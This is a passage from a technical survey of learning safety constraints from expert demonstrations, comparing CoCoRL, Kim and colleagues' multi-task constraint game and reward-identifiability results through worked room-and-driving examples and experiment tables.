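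In practice the learner has only a finite number of recordings from each expert, so its averages are estimates. Lindner and colleagues show that, with enough recordings, a policy in the estimated hull is very unlikely to exceed a threshold by more than a chosen margin. Halving the margin takes about four times as many recordings. A stricter version keeps only the points that lie in every hull the estimates allow, but there may be none if each expert has few recordings.

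They also prove that the hull is the largest set that is certain to be safe without further assumptions. If the true constraints allowed only the policies in the hull, every demonstration would still be safe. Each expert's policy would also still be the best one allowed, because a policy that is best among a wider set is also best among any narrower set that includes it. No demonstration could therefore rule out these constraints, even if the rewards were known, so knowing the rewards wouldn't enlarge the hull.

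The hull may be safe and still be too small to be useful. Lindner and colleagues measure this by regret, which is the reward of the best safe policy minus the reward of the best policy in the hull. They prove that expected regret falls to zero as the number of experts grows, under these conditions:

- The rewards of new tasks come from the same distribution as the experts' rewards.
- All of these rewards are weighted sums of the same features.
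- Each expert is optimal for their own reward, or noisily optimal.

The proof for optimal experts uses the fact that the true safe set has flat sides. The best safe policy for a linear reward can then always be found at a corner, and an optimal expert will usually demonstrate one. If the safe set has at most *N* corners, the chance of any regret on a new task is at most δ once the number of experts *k* satisfies

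$$k\;\ge\;\frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-\delta/N)} .$$

With δ = 0.1, this comes to about 460 experts for 10 corners and about 6,900 for 100. The number of corners can rise steeply with the number of features, so a problem with many features may require very many experts.

The theorem is only about regret, although the paper's abstract describes the result as convergence to the true safe set. If the experts are strictly optimal and no task makes a particular corner the best choice, no expert demonstrates that corner and the hull never reaches it. For instance, if B is the best permitted route on every task, the learned set stays at B, with zero regret. The hull approaches the whole safe set only if every corner has some chance of appearing in the demonstrations, as it does with noisy experts who occasionally try any safe policy.

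### Finding unsafe policies without knowing the rewards

If the experts are optimal, we can also use the hull to identify some policies that must be unsafe. Suppose a fourth driver speeds 10% of the time and is too close 55% of the time. Driver 3's features equal half of this driver's plus a quarter of Driver 1's and a quarter of Driver 2's.

Driver 3's driving must serve Driver 3's goals at least as well as Driver 1's or Driver 2's driving would, or Driver 3 would have driven differently. Suppose it serves them strictly better than at least one of the two. Measured by those goals, the reward for Driver 3's driving is an average of the rewards for the other three drivers' driving, so the fourth driver's reward must be higher than Driver 3's to make up for the shortfall. Driver 3 would have preferred to drive like the fourth driver, and must not have done so because driving that way is forbidden.

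This is the argument from better trajectories again, but without a known reward. It requires rewards to be linear in the features and each expert to prefer some of the demonstrated policies to others. The policy of the driver who neither speeds nor gets too close is in neither set, so the learner can't tell whether it is safe. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a learner able to ask for more demonstrations could start with such undecided policies. Without those demonstrations, CoCoRL forbids these policies along with the provably unsafe ones.

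### Why one penalty may not replace the constraint

A more familiar approach is to use inverse reinforcement learning to find a penalty that explains all the experts, then add it to the reward of any new task. Lindner and colleagues show in Proposition 2 that such a penalty may not exist, even if the learner knows every expert's reward.

Two reward functions, *r*₁ and *r*₂, each have an optimal safe policy in the same constrained environment. The learner searches for a single function *ĉ*(*s*,*a*) such that the first policy is optimal for *r*₁ + *ĉ* and the second for *r*₂ + *ĉ*, with no separate constraint. According to the proposition, such a function is not guaranteed to exist without additional assumptions.

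The soft rule that allows A on one trip in four gives a small example. On the original task, the expert's split between A and B is optimal without a constraint only if the two routes tie, so the penalty on A must exceed the penalty on B by exactly 2. On a second task, the route through B has length 3 instead of 4. The expert splits trips the same way, but the difference must now be exactly 1, so no fixed penalties can meet both conditions.

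Lindner and colleagues' proof uses two actions and two constraints, each of which limits one action to half the time. The only permitted policy is to choose each action with probability one half. If one task rewards the actions equally and another gives the second action an extra point, no penalty shared by the two tasks can make the actions tie in both.

Both examples depend on a soft constraint, under which the best policy is random. If the rule bans A outright and rewards are bounded, a single large penalty on A will keep the agent out on every task. The proposition also assumes the penalty is the same size on every task. Kim and colleagues note that the proposition doesn't apply to their method, which scales the learned constraint separately for each task.

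### Tests on grids and at an intersection

In the 2024 version of the paper, Lindner and colleagues test CoCoRL on 10-by-10 grids with 20 goal cells and 10 cells where the agent's visits are restricted, under four constraints with random limits. The features are the agent's discounted visits to each state-action pair. They compare CoCoRL with three kinds of inverse reinforcement learning. The first infers a reward for each expert and averages them, the second infers the rewards together with a shared penalty, and the third is given the true rewards and infers only the penalty. They also compare it with an idealised imitator that stores every expert's policy and replays whichever earns the most reward on the new task.

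They ran each method with 100 random seeds in three settings: the original task, new goals in the same grid, and a change in how the agent moves. In the last setting, the agent made a random move 20% of the time during the demonstrations but always moved as intended afterwards. CoCoRL returned safe policies throughout and came closer to the best safe reward as it was given more demonstrations. None of the three inverse reinforcement learning methods learned safe policies, including the one that was given the true rewards.

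The imitator matched CoCoRL exactly on the original task and with new goals. It became unsafe when the movement changed, because the same choices now led the agent to the restricted cells more often. CoCoRL stayed safe because it searches for a new policy whose visits still fall inside the hull. In the 2023 version, Lindner and colleagues tried the opposite change on smaller 3-by-3 grids, adding random moves after the demonstrations, and CoCoRL was again safe.

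The other test used a driving simulator, in which a car approaches a four-way intersection and turns left, turns right or goes straight. The constraints limited how often four bad events could occur.

| Event | Limit on share of steps |
|---|---|
| Over the speed limit | 20% |
| Too close to another car | 20% |
| Collision | 5% |
| Off the road | 10% |

These limits are loose for a real road. A policy that collides in 4% of its steps counts as safe, so the safety results show only that the averages stayed within the limits. The demonstrations came from simulated drivers with different goals and preferences about speed and heading, each optimised under the true constraints. The hull used only the four features in the table.

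Lindner and colleagues again tested three settings, with five random seeds each. The first kept the original tasks. In the second, the demonstrations showed only left and right turns, and the agent then had to go straight. In the third, the demonstrations took place among defensive drivers, and the agent then had to drive among aggressive ones.

Every policy that CoCoRL found inside the hull was safe, and with about 200 demonstrations its policies also earned high rewards. When the hull was small, the search sometimes found no policy. The car then fell back on a default controller, which kept it still before the intersection and earned no reward. This controller was part of the experiment's design, not learned from the demonstrations.

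The policies from inverse reinforcement learning got decent rewards but often broke the constraints. They usually avoided crashes, which also lower the reward, but ignored the speed limit and the distance to other cars. They broke the constraints more often on the new task, probably because the learned penalty was no longer the right size. The imitator did better than CoCoRL on the original tasks because it had perfect copies of the experts' policies and didn't have to search for one. It did much worse when the task was to go straight, and it was unsafe among aggressive drivers.

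### Whether the learner can only replay the experts

Kim and colleagues call CoCoRL an elegant solution but object that it forces the learner to replay earlier expert behaviour. They think it can't generalise meaningfully and might be "extremely suboptimal on any new task".

This is right when the features are as fine as the state-action pairs. How often a policy visits each pair determines which actions it takes in every state it reaches. A policy in the hull therefore visits each pair exactly as often as an agent that picks an expert at random and copies that expert for the whole trip. Its reward is an average of the experts' rewards, so it can't beat the best expert. The grids had 100 cells and five actions, so there were 500 such features. CoCoRL did exactly as well as the imitator whenever the movement stayed the same. In the four rooms, an agent that has seen only trips through B has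 no policy left once someone locks B.

The objection is much weaker when there are few features, because many different policies can have the same four feature averages. For example, a car that goes straight can speed and tailgate exactly as often as cars that turn. This is how CoCoRL learned to go straight from demonstrations of left and right turns.

However, that result depended on which features were used to build the hull. The simulator had nine, including one that records whether the car reached its goal by going straight. For simplicity, Lindner and colleagues left out the five that the constraints didn't depend on. They say the method also works with all nine if the demonstrations are more numerous and more diverse. But if every demonstrator turns, the feature for going straight is zero in every demonstration, and so it is zero everywhere in the hull. A policy that goes straight to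 its goal would then be outside the hull, however many demonstrations of turning the learner was given.

So the choice of features decides how far the agent can generalise, and leaving one out means assuming it is harmless. Suppose the only feature in the four rooms is whether the floor is wet, and only A is wet. C and D then have the same features as B, so the hull permits both after a single trip through B, which is correct in the example. But if C had a dry floor and a live wire, the hull would still permit it, and the safety guarantee wouldn't apply because the true cost depends on a feature missing from the list. According to Lindner and colleagues, the method's two main limitations are that it needs suitable features and that it assumes every demonstration is safe. A single unsafe expert can extend the hull beyond the true safe set.

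### Discouraging the unfamiliar without banning it

A learner can also make unfamiliar behaviour less attractive without ruling it out. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, train a classifier to estimate how likely it is that the experts visited a given state. When that estimate is low, a safety penalty largely replaces the task reward. Training also lowers the estimated value of an action in such a state if that value exceeds a limit taken from the nearest demonstrated state.

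This design is partly a response to methods that multiply scores along a whole trip, which can make an agent very conservative. The design lets its agent enter an unfamiliar state and still learn which actions lead back to familiar ones.

This lets the agent act when B is locked, but it may choose the wrong action. If every step away from the demonstrated route carries the same penalty, the agent will go through A, as it did when A, C and D had equal costs.

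## Fourth view: use many tasks and ask for safe behaviour, not the true constraint

That agent could have picked C over A if it had also watched the expert go through C on another errand. Kim and colleagues build on this idea by collecting demonstrations of several tasks that share one safety rule. They judge a learned constraint by how safely and how well an agent behaves under it, and care much less about whether it matches the true constraint.

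### A game between a policy and a constraint

They start with a single task, which they describe as a game. One player picks a policy π. The other picks a constraint *c* from a given class of candidates, along with the multiplier λ. The payoff is

$$G(\pi,c,\lambda)=\bigl[J_r(\pi_E)-\lambda J_c(\pi_E)\bigr]-\bigl[J_r(\pi)-\lambda J_c(\pi)\bigr],$$

which is the expert's penalised reward minus the learner's. The policy player wants this to be small and the constraint player wants it to be large, so the constraint player looks for costs that the learner incurs and the expert doesn't.

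In each round, the policy trains under a cost limit equal to the expert's cost. The constraint player then picks the constraint that best separates all the policies so far from the expert, with a small extra term that keeps its choice from changing sharply between rounds. The player's regret is how much better it would have done by using the single best constraint in every round. Kim and colleagues use a standard rule under which the average regret shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

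Their Theorem 3.1 turns this into a guarantee. Let *c*\* be the true constraint, *T* the number of steps in an episode and *ē* the average regret per step. If *c*\* is in the class of candidates, then at least one constraint from the rounds played gives a policy π with

$$J_{c^*}(\pi)-J_{c^*}(\pi_E)\le \bar e\,T\qquad\text{and}\qquad J_r(\pi)\ge J_r(\pi_E).$$

The policy earns at least the expert's reward, and its true cost exceeds the expert's by at most a shrinking error.

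The reward half holds because the expert's policy always meets the cost limit, so the best policy within that limit earns at least as much reward as the expert. For the cost half, the best single constraint separates the policies from the expert at least as well as *c*\* does. The policies' average excess true cost is therefore at most *ēT*, so the excess in at least one round is also at most *ēT*.

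In the four rooms, suppose the first constraint allows everything. The first policy goes through A and has a true cost of 1. The constraint player then puts a cost on A, and every later policy goes through B. The bound is 0.1 after ten rounds and 0.01 after a hundred.

However, a constraint that forbids too much also satisfies the theorem. An agent that has learned {A, C, D} goes through B, earns −4 like the expert, and has a true cost of zero, so both inequalities hold with no error. A constraint that rules out everything except the expert's exact behaviour would satisfy the theorem on any task. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the single-task game can end with such a constraint, and that the entropy bonus in policy training encourages this.

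### One constraint for several tasks

The multi-task version adds up the payoffs of *K* tasks, each with its own reward, expert and policy:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}G_k(\pi_k,c,\lambda_k).$$

The constraint *c* has no task index because it must be the same for every task. The multiplier is indexed by task, so the size of the penalty can differ between tasks, which is sometimes necessary for soft rules.

The method considers only constraints that every demonstrated expert satisfies and trains each policy with a cost limit of zero. With a strictly optimal expert, three tasks are enough to determine the constraints in the four rooms.

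| Task | Length through A | B | C | D | Expert takes | Rules that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | B | {A}, {A, C}, {A, D}, {A, C, D} |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 | C | {A}, {A, D} |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 | D | {A} |

On tasks 2 and 3 the expert takes the shortest possible route, so these trips give no sign that any rule exists. They still help because they prove that C and D are safe. All the evidence against A comes from task 1. Without that task, the learner would have no information about A or B.

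Suppose that instead of tasks 2 and 3, the learner sees a task with lengths 3, 4, 6 and 7. The expert goes through B again, and the same four rules still fit. Fifty more tasks like this one would teach the learner nothing, because tasks help only when they send the expert to different places.

### When the experts pin down the constraint

Kim and colleagues give a geometric condition for identifying the true constraint. They treat each expert's occupancy measure as a point, with one coordinate for each state-action pair. The policies whose total cost is zero lie on a hyperplane, a flat surface in many dimensions, which separates the safe policies from the unsafe ones. An expert who could get more reward by breaking the constraint lies on this hyperplane. Enough such experts determine where it is, just as two points determine a line.

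Their Lemma 3.2 assumes |*S*||*A*| distinct optimal experts, as many as there are state-action pairs. No expert's occupancy measure may be a mixture of the others', and each must lie in the interior of the set of possible occupancy measures. The claim is that *c*\* is then the only vector, up to scale, that is orthogonal to every difference between successive experts' occupancy measures, meaning that it gives each difference a total cost of zero.

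The geometric idea is right, but the uniqueness claim is too strong. We can check it with the soft rule, which allows A on at most a quarter of trips. We write this rule with a threshold of zero by giving A a cost of 3 and every other room a cost of −1. The total cost is then zero exactly when the expert uses A on a quarter of trips. The test uses three tasks on which A is the shortest route and the second-shortest is B, C or D.

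| Expert | Share of trips through A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

The difference between experts 1 and 2 is (0, 0.75, −0.75, 0). Its dot product with a cost vector is zero whenever B and C cost the same. Likewise, the difference between experts 2 and 3 requires only that C and D cost the same. So the true costs (3, −1, −1, −1) pass the lemma's test, but so do (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 0). Adding more experts can't rule out the all-ones vector, which passes in every problem because the shares in an occupancy measure add up to 1, so the differences add up to zero.

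The known threshold rules out more candidates, because it requires each of these experts to have a total cost of exactly zero, which is stronger than requiring equal totals. The all-ones vector fails because it gives every expert a total of 1, and (1, 0, 0, 0) fails because it gives 0.25. Only multiples of (3, −1, −1, −1) remain, and the multiple must be positive because the experts would have used A more often if they could.

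Three experts were enough here, although the lemma requires four. A fourth expert who used A a quarter of the time would have been a mixture of the first three.

The interior condition is also stricter than it needs to be. It requires each expert to use all four routes at least occasionally, but an exactly optimal expert would use B, C and D together only if they were the same length. Otherwise, it would earn more by moving trips to the shortest of them. An entropy bonus would spread the experts over all the routes. Kim and colleagues also give a version of the condition that requires only that the constraint limit each expert, as it does for the three in the table.

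### What stays hidden when actions have later effects

Each trip through the rooms involves a single choice. When there are several states, the agent's choice now affects where it can be later, and this limits which occupancy measures are possible. With μ(*s*) for the probability of starting in state *s*, every policy satisfies one flow equation per state:

$$\sum_a\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a').$$

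The left side is the time spent in *s*, and the right side adds up arrivals in *s*, either at the start or from earlier states. Because these |*S*| equations hold for every policy, there are |*S*| independent ways to change a cost function that shift all policies' totals by the same amount. One is to add a constant to every cost (the all-ones direction again), which the zero threshold rules out. The remaining |*S*| − 1 are forms of potential shaping that leave every total unchanged, so they can't be detected from any demonstration in this environment.

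The smallest case has two states and two actions. An agent starts in state 1 and can stay or switch at each step, with a discount factor of γ = 0.5. The true rule allows it to spend at most a quarter of its discounted time in state 2. We can write this rule as a cost of −1 in state 1 and 3 in state 2, with a total discounted cost of at most zero. Two experts each spend exactly a quarter of their discounted time in state 2, and both cost functions below give each expert a total of zero.

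| State and action | Expert 1's share | Expert 2's share | True cost | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | 0.45 | 0.30 | −1 | −1 |
| 1, switch | 0.30 | 0.45 | −1 | 0 |
| 2, stay | 0.20 | 0.05 | 3 | 2 |
| 2, switch | 0.05 | 0.20 | 3 | 1 |

The second cost function adds 1 to the cost of entering state 2, then subtracts 1 for each step the agent stays there and 2 when it leaves. Each step counts half as much as the one before, so leaving on the next step subtracts 2 × ½ = 1, and staying forever subtracts ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. The changes cancel for every policy, not just for these two experts.

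So the demonstrations identify exactly which policies the rule permits in this environment, but not the cost of each action. The cost of switching out of state 2 could be 3 or 1. The difference would matter if the agent started in state 2 instead. Even if it left at once and never returned, it would spend half its discounted time in state 2, twice the limit. This policy is forbidden under the true costs, but its total under the other costs is exactly zero, so they would permit it. A user who knew that the cost depended only on the state could rule out the other costs, because they differ between the two actions in state 2.

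Two experts are also enough in this case. The four experts in the lemma would be impossible to find, because the policies that exactly meet the limit lie on a line segment, and at least two of any four points on a segment are mixtures of the others.

### Enough tasks for an average guarantee

Kim and colleagues admit that their geometric condition is strong, because it requires experts on a large and diverse set of tasks. They also argue that a learner doesn't need to identify the constraint everywhere if the agent will only have reason to visit some states. Their statistical alternative is to assume that tasks are drawn independently from one distribution, and to ask how well an agent will do on average on new tasks from that distribution.

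For each candidate constraint *c*, let *V*(*c*) be the average, over all possible tasks, of how much more cost the trained policy incurs than the expert, as measured by *c* itself. The learner can only estimate this from the *K* tasks it has seen. Lemma 3.3 gives the number of tasks that makes all of these estimates accurate to within η, with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$K\;\ge\;O\!\left(\log\!\left(\frac{|\mathcal F_c|}{\delta}\right)\frac{(2T)^2}{\eta^2}\right),$$

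where |ℱ꜀| is the number of candidates. The proof applies a standard bound on the error of an average to each candidate, then adds up the chances of failure.

With four rooms, there are 15 candidate sets that leave at least one room open. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula in the proof gives about 1,280 tasks, although three well-chosen ones were enough in the example. The bound is large because it has to hold for any distribution of tasks. Doubling the number of candidate sets adds only about 140 tasks, but halving the error quadruples the number of tasks.

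Theorem 3.5 then says what such a learner achieves. It assumes that the experts obey the true constraint on average and that every candidate leaves the agent something it can do. With enough tasks, at least one constraint from the rounds played will, with probability at least 1 − δ, satisfy

$$\mathbb E\bigl[J_{c^*}(\pi_k)-J_{c^*}(\pi_E^k)\bigr]\le \bar e\,T+3\eta T,$$

$$\mathbb E\bigl[J_{r_k}(\pi_k)-J_{r_k}(\pi_E^k)\bigr]\ge -2\eta T,$$

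where the averages are over new tasks *k*. The reward half follows from the fact that the learned constraint permits every demonstrated expert. With enough tasks, it will also permit the expert's behaviour on all but a fraction η of new ones. When it does, the agent earns at least as much as the expert would. When it doesn't, the agent can lose up to 2*T*, because the reward for each step is between −1 and 1.

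Unlike Theorem 3.1, this theorem penalises forbidding too much. A learner that forbids C and D does nothing wrong on task 1. But if C or D is often the best route in new tasks, its agent will earn much less reward than the expert and violate the second inequality.

The proof of the cost half has a gap if costs can be negative. Suppose two routes are permitted, a longer one with cost −0.5 and a shorter one with cost 0, and a cautious expert takes the longer one. Even an agent that knows the true constraint will take the shorter route and exceed the expert's cost by 0.5, and adding more tasks won't reduce the difference. The agent breaks no rule, so the gap is harmless in this example. The gap disappears when costs are never negative, as with a hard constraint.

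### What an average leaves out

Suppose D is the best permitted route on only 1% of tasks. A learner that sees a hundred tasks has a 37% chance of never seeing the expert use D, and may then forbid it. But the mistake will affect only 1% of future tasks. In general, demonstrations are most likely to miss the rooms that the agent is least likely to need.

This is much more reassuring about lost reward than about danger. If we add a forbidden room E that is the shortest route on 1% of tasks, there is the same 37% chance that none of the hundred tasks shows the expert avoiding E. The learner may then leave E open, and the agent will go through it whenever it is the shortest route. The average true cost is only 0.01, which the theorem could easily allow, even if a single trip through E destroys the robot.

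The guarantee also stops holding if the distribution of tasks changes. If someone locks B permanently, the agent will need C and D far more often than the experts did, so an error that was rare becomes common.

### The ant under a speed limit and a boundary

Kim and colleagues first tested the single-task game on the simulated ant, which earns reward for moving in one direction. One constraint limited its speed to 0.75, and the other kept it on one side of a line with a slope of 0.5. For each constraint, they trained an expert that knew the true rule and recorded 20 trajectories. They restricted the learned constraint to a linear form.

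They compared the results with their own version of Chou and colleagues' method, averaging over three random seeds. The last two columns of this table show values relative to the expert's.

| | Error in the constraint | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, round 1 | 0.052 | −569 | −270 |
| Position, round 10 | 0.000 | +72 | −134 |
| Position, Chou-style baseline | 0.311 | −385 | +1,958 |
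| Speed, round 1 | 0.249 | −12 | +244 |
| Speed, round 10 | 0.006 | +47 | +22 |
| Speed, Chou-style baseline | 0.246 | +28 | +135 |

By round 10, the game had found both constraints almost exactly, and its policies got more reward than the experts. Under the speed limit, the policy's cost was still slightly higher than the expert's.

The comparison with the baseline is less informative than it looks, because the baseline is a modified version of Chou and colleagues' method. Chou and colleagues sample evenly from the trajectories that beat the expert. This was impractical for an ant with about 30 state dimensions and more than 1,000 time steps, so Kim and colleagues trained policies to find them instead. They also replaced the integer program with a regression, because they assume only that the expert is safe on average. They therefore tested the idea of estimating the constraint once from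 such trajectories, without the proofs that make the original method attractive. On the speed task, the baseline's error was almost the same as the game's after one round, so the game's advantage there seems to come from repeating the process.

The practical version of the game also differs from the one in the theorems. It trains the constraint by regression, with a target of 1 for the learner's states and −1 for the expert's. It starts each policy as an imitation of the expert and loosens the cost limit at first so that a bad early constraint doesn't stop the policy from learning.

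In a second test, Kim and colleagues added random noise to the experts' actions. The learned constraints no longer matched the true ones exactly, but the policies still earned more than the noisy experts and were just as safe. This is their best evidence that good behaviour doesn't require recovering the true constraints exactly.

### Ten goals in one maze

The multi-task experiment put the ant in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. The ant could walk through walls, but each step inside one had a cost of 1. Each of the ten tasks had a different goal in the rightmost column and two possible starting points on the left. The learner saw expert demonstrations of all ten tasks but never interacted with the true maze. To save training time, a planner chose the sequence of cells, and ready-made controllers walked the ant between them.

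After one round, the policies matched the experts in reward and safety on all ten tasks, averaged over three seeds. After several more rounds, the network had approximately recovered the whole maze. Kim and colleagues also trained networks on one task at a time and tried two ways of combining them. They print the resulting grids, so readers can count the errors.

| How they trained the constraint | Safe cells marked as wall | Goals marked as wall |
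|---|---|---|
| One task | 15 | 7 of 10 |
| Ten separate networks, averaged | 16 | 6 of 10 |
| Ten separate networks, maximum | 33 | 10 of 10 |
| One network, all ten tasks | 0 | 0 of 10 |

All the grids include every real wall, so they err only by forbidding too much. The network trained on one task would stop the ant from reaching seven of the ten goals. Averaging ten such networks barely helps, and taking their maximum would stop the ant from reaching any goal.

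The four rooms show why combining the networks fails. If each learner sees one task and forbids everything its expert didn't use, the three learners forbid {A, C, D}, {A, B, D} and {A, B, C}. Room C is safe, and the expert in task 2 used it, but the other two learners forbid it. The same happens with B and D, so the average forbids all four rooms. The maximum does too, because it forbids any room that at least one learner forbids. When one network trains on all the tasks together, a single expert's visit to C counts against forbidding C on any task.

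Kim and colleagues did not try the minimum, which forbids a room only if every learner forbids it. In the four rooms, this gives exactly {A}. On a real maze it would be riskier, because if a single network missed a wall, the minimum would not forbid it, even if every other network did.

The experiment is good evidence that several tasks can prevent false walls, but all ten goals appeared in training, so it doesn't directly test an agent on a new goal. It also used only one maze, with goals that covered the whole of one side. A learner with ten tasks that all led to the same corner would probably have done no better than the single-task network.

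### Whether exact recovery is the right goal

Kim and colleagues call constraint recovery a "red herring on realistic problems" because it needs assumptions that rarely hold. Chou and colleagues do aim to recover constraints, and argue that when a car must avoid something, an explicit unsafe set is more useful than a penalty and can be easier to interpret. Such a set also carries over between tasks. For example, the scene of an accident is off limits wherever the car is heading.

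The two sides agree about using many tasks. In 2018, Chou and colleagues posed the problem of learning a constraint shared across tasks, and Kim and colleagues describe that paper as perhaps the most similar to their own. Kim and colleagues also argue that its focus on recovering the true constraint prevents its theory from handling suboptimal experts. This is overstated, because Chou and colleagues allow for an expert whose route is longer than the best one by up to a known factor. Kim and colleagues' theorems don't need such a factor, which is an advantage when the experts are people.

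A defender of recovery can also say that the criticism targets a stronger goal than Chou and colleagues set themselves. They claim to find only the part of the constraint that the demonstrations prove. That part stays valid on any later task in the same environment, whereas Theorem 3.5 covers only tasks from the original distribution. Kim and colleagues could reply that proving only part of the constraint doesn't make an agent safe, and that a bound on the agent's behaviour is closer to what a user wants.

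Recent experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that better constraint recovery and safer behaviour often go together. They compared their method with an earlier one that learns from a fixed dataset, testing both in four simulated mazes. They measured recovery as the area shared by the learned and true unsafe regions, divided by the total area the two regions cover. Their method averaged 0.71 and the earlier one 0.43. When they used the learned constraints to plan routes from new starting points, their method's constraints also led to less time in unsafe areas in all four mazes.

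| Maze | Time in violation, earlier method | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 17.4% | 4.2% |
| Wide | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| Disk | 14.0% | 8.0% |
| Zigzag | 20.9% | 9.3% |

They marked the worst-scoring 15% of each map as unsafe to compare the regions fairly, so the overlap measures whether a method puts the unsafe region in the right place, not whether it forbids too much. They did not report the overlap for their five more complex robot tasks, where they judged the neural constraints only by reward and violations. In such cases, even researchers who want to recover the true constraint may have to settle for testing behaviour.

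Even a perfect learner may not recover the true constraint. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) consider a driver who must avoid a tree. A car that is close to the tree and moving fast will hit it whatever the driver does. A safe expert never gets into that position, so a learner can't tell from the demonstrations whether only the tree is forbidden or also the states in which a crash has become inevitable. Qadri and colleagues prove that an idealised version of Kim and colleagues' game forbids both. When they ran the multi-task method on a simulated car with a round obstacle, the learned region resembled this larger set. They stopped at about 200 tasks because the method trains a full policy for each one, and more would have taken too much computation.

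Forbidding the larger set does not change the best safe policy for the same car, because any policy that enters that set will hit the tree anyway. This fits Kim and colleagues' view that behaviour matters more than the exact constraint, at least while the vehicle stays the same.

How much it matters to recover the true constraint depends on the agent's later tasks. If new tasks can make any of the four rooms the shortest route, an agent that always matches the expert must have learned exactly {A}, and the two goals become the same. If B will always be the best permitted route, the learner's mistakes about C and D do no harm. A factory that gives its robot a fixed list of jobs can check which case applies, but the owner of a household robot usually can't.

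## First dispute: whether a learned constraint transfers better than a reward penalty

The owner of a household robot could keep it out of room A by subtracting points from every route through A, rather than forbidding the room. With a penalty of 2.5, the route through A scores −4.5 and the route through B scores −4, so the robot goes through B, as the expert did. If a penalty reproduces the expert's behaviour, it isn't obvious what a learner gains by inferring a constraint.

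The difference appears when the task changes. Suppose the routes through A, B, C and D have lengths 2, 7, 8 and 9 on a new task.

| What the robot learned | Original task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| penalty of 2.5 on A | B (−4 against −4.5) | A (−4.5 against −7) |
| penalty of 10 on A | B (−4 against −12) | B (−7 against −12) |
| ban on A | B | B |

The demonstrations show only that the penalty must be above 2, while the new task requires one above 5. A learner could pick a larger penalty to be safe, but the usual training loop stops increasing the penalty once the agent behaves like the expert.

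Scobee and Sastry argue that a simple reward plus a set of hard constraints often describes behaviour more succinctly than a reward alone. Researchers who infer rewards have long made a similar claim for rewards. According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, the main motivation for inverse reinforcement learning is that a reward is the most succinct and transferable description of a task, because it doesn't depend on how actions move the agent around.

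### What a known constraint hides about the reward

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the reverse of constraint learning, in which the learner knows the constraint and has to infer the reward. Their results are useful here because they work out which explanations of the same behaviour a learner can't tell apart.

Recall that with a strictly convex regulariser, and under a mild condition, the constrained problem has the same solution as an ordinary one with a modified reward. That reward is

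$$r-\sum_i\xi_i^{*}c_i ,$$

where the *cᵢ* are the cost functions and the ξᵢ\* are the best multipliers, none of them negative. But the multipliers depend on the reward, the dynamics and the thresholds. The penalty that reproduces the expert in one environment may therefore be the wrong size in another.

Their Example 4.4 has one state and two actions, with rewards 0 and 2 and an entropy bonus. Without a constraint, the expert would choose the second action 88% of the time. The constraint limits that action to 75%, so the expert chooses it 75% of the time.

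A learner that ignores the rule infers from the 75–25 split that the second action is worth log 3, or about 1.10, more than the first. This rules out the true gap of 2. The missing 0.90 is the multiplier ξ\*, which this learner has in effect subtracted from the reward. A learner that accounts for the rule can infer only that the gap is at least 1.10, because any larger gap would produce the same split.

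Now suppose, as in constraint learning, the learner knows the gap is 2 and has to explain the 75%. A limit of 75% and a penalty of 0.90 both fit perfectly. If the reward of the second action later rises from 2 to 3, an agent with the limit stays at 75%, while an agent with the penalty goes up to 89% and breaks the rule. This is the soft version of what happened in room A.

Theorem 4.5 describes all the rewards that explain a given expert. Write ρ for the expert's occupancy measure and *f* for the regulariser. If *f* is smooth, a reward explains the expert exactly when it has the form

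$$r=\nabla f(\rho)+u+\sum_{i}\xi_i c_i-\sum_{(s,a)}\nu_{s,a}\,e_{s,a},\qquad \xi_i\ge 0,\ \nu_{s,a}\ge 0 .$$

- *u* is any potential shaping.
- The terms ξᵢ*cᵢ* add reward to whatever a constraint limits, but only for constraints that the expert meets exactly. Together they form a cone, a set in which one can scale any member up and add members together.
- The terms ν*e* lower the reward of single state-action pairs, but only pairs that the expert never uses. With an entropy bonus, the expert uses every pair at least occasionally, so these terms disappear.

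Suppose the expert in the four rooms is strictly optimal, with no entropy bonus, and the learner knows that A is banned. The expert goes through B, which shows that B is at least as good as C and D. The learner can still raise the reward of A without limit because of the cone, or lower it without limit because of the last terms. So if someone makes A safe and lifts the ban, the learner cannot tell whether the expert would want to go through it.

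### How much a reward has to match to transfer

In Theorem 4.12, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider when recovered rewards transfer to new environments. They require every reward the learner might recover to lead to the same behaviour as the true one, for all dynamics close to the original and every possible constraint threshold. For regularisers like entropy, they prove that this happens if and only if every recovered reward equals the true reward plus a constant. Any other difference, including potential shaping, changes behaviour under some slightly different dynamics.

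If the learner may use any reward function and there is more than one state, it can't meet this condition, because shaping alone leaves too many alternatives. The learner has to restrict the rewards it considers. For rewards that are weighted sums of chosen features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the learner recovers the reward exactly if zero is the only allowed reward that can also be built from shaping terms and cost functions. Checking this requires knowing the dynamics and the constraints, so a learner that doesn't know the constraints can't do it.

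The experiment tested the idea on a grid of 36 cells with two restricted areas. Every learner received the expert's exact occupancy measure. Two learners were also given the constraints, and two ignored them. The experiment measured how far each learner's policy fell short of the expert's objective, first with the constraints in place and then after they were lifted.

| Learner | Cells that may carry reward | Loss with constraints | Loss without constraints |
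|---|---|---|---|
| knows the constraints | 20 on the boundary | almost zero | almost zero |
| knows the constraints | all 36 | almost zero | 0.0017 |
| ignores the constraints | 20 on the boundary | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| ignores the constraints | all 36 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

In the last two rows, which matter most for this dispute, the more flexible reward fit much better during training but did twice as badly afterwards. With all 36 cells available, the learner could imitate the constraints by giving restricted cells low rewards, and it kept avoiding those cells once they were no longer restricted. A learner with fewer options couldn't imitate the constraints as well, so less of this avoidance carried over.

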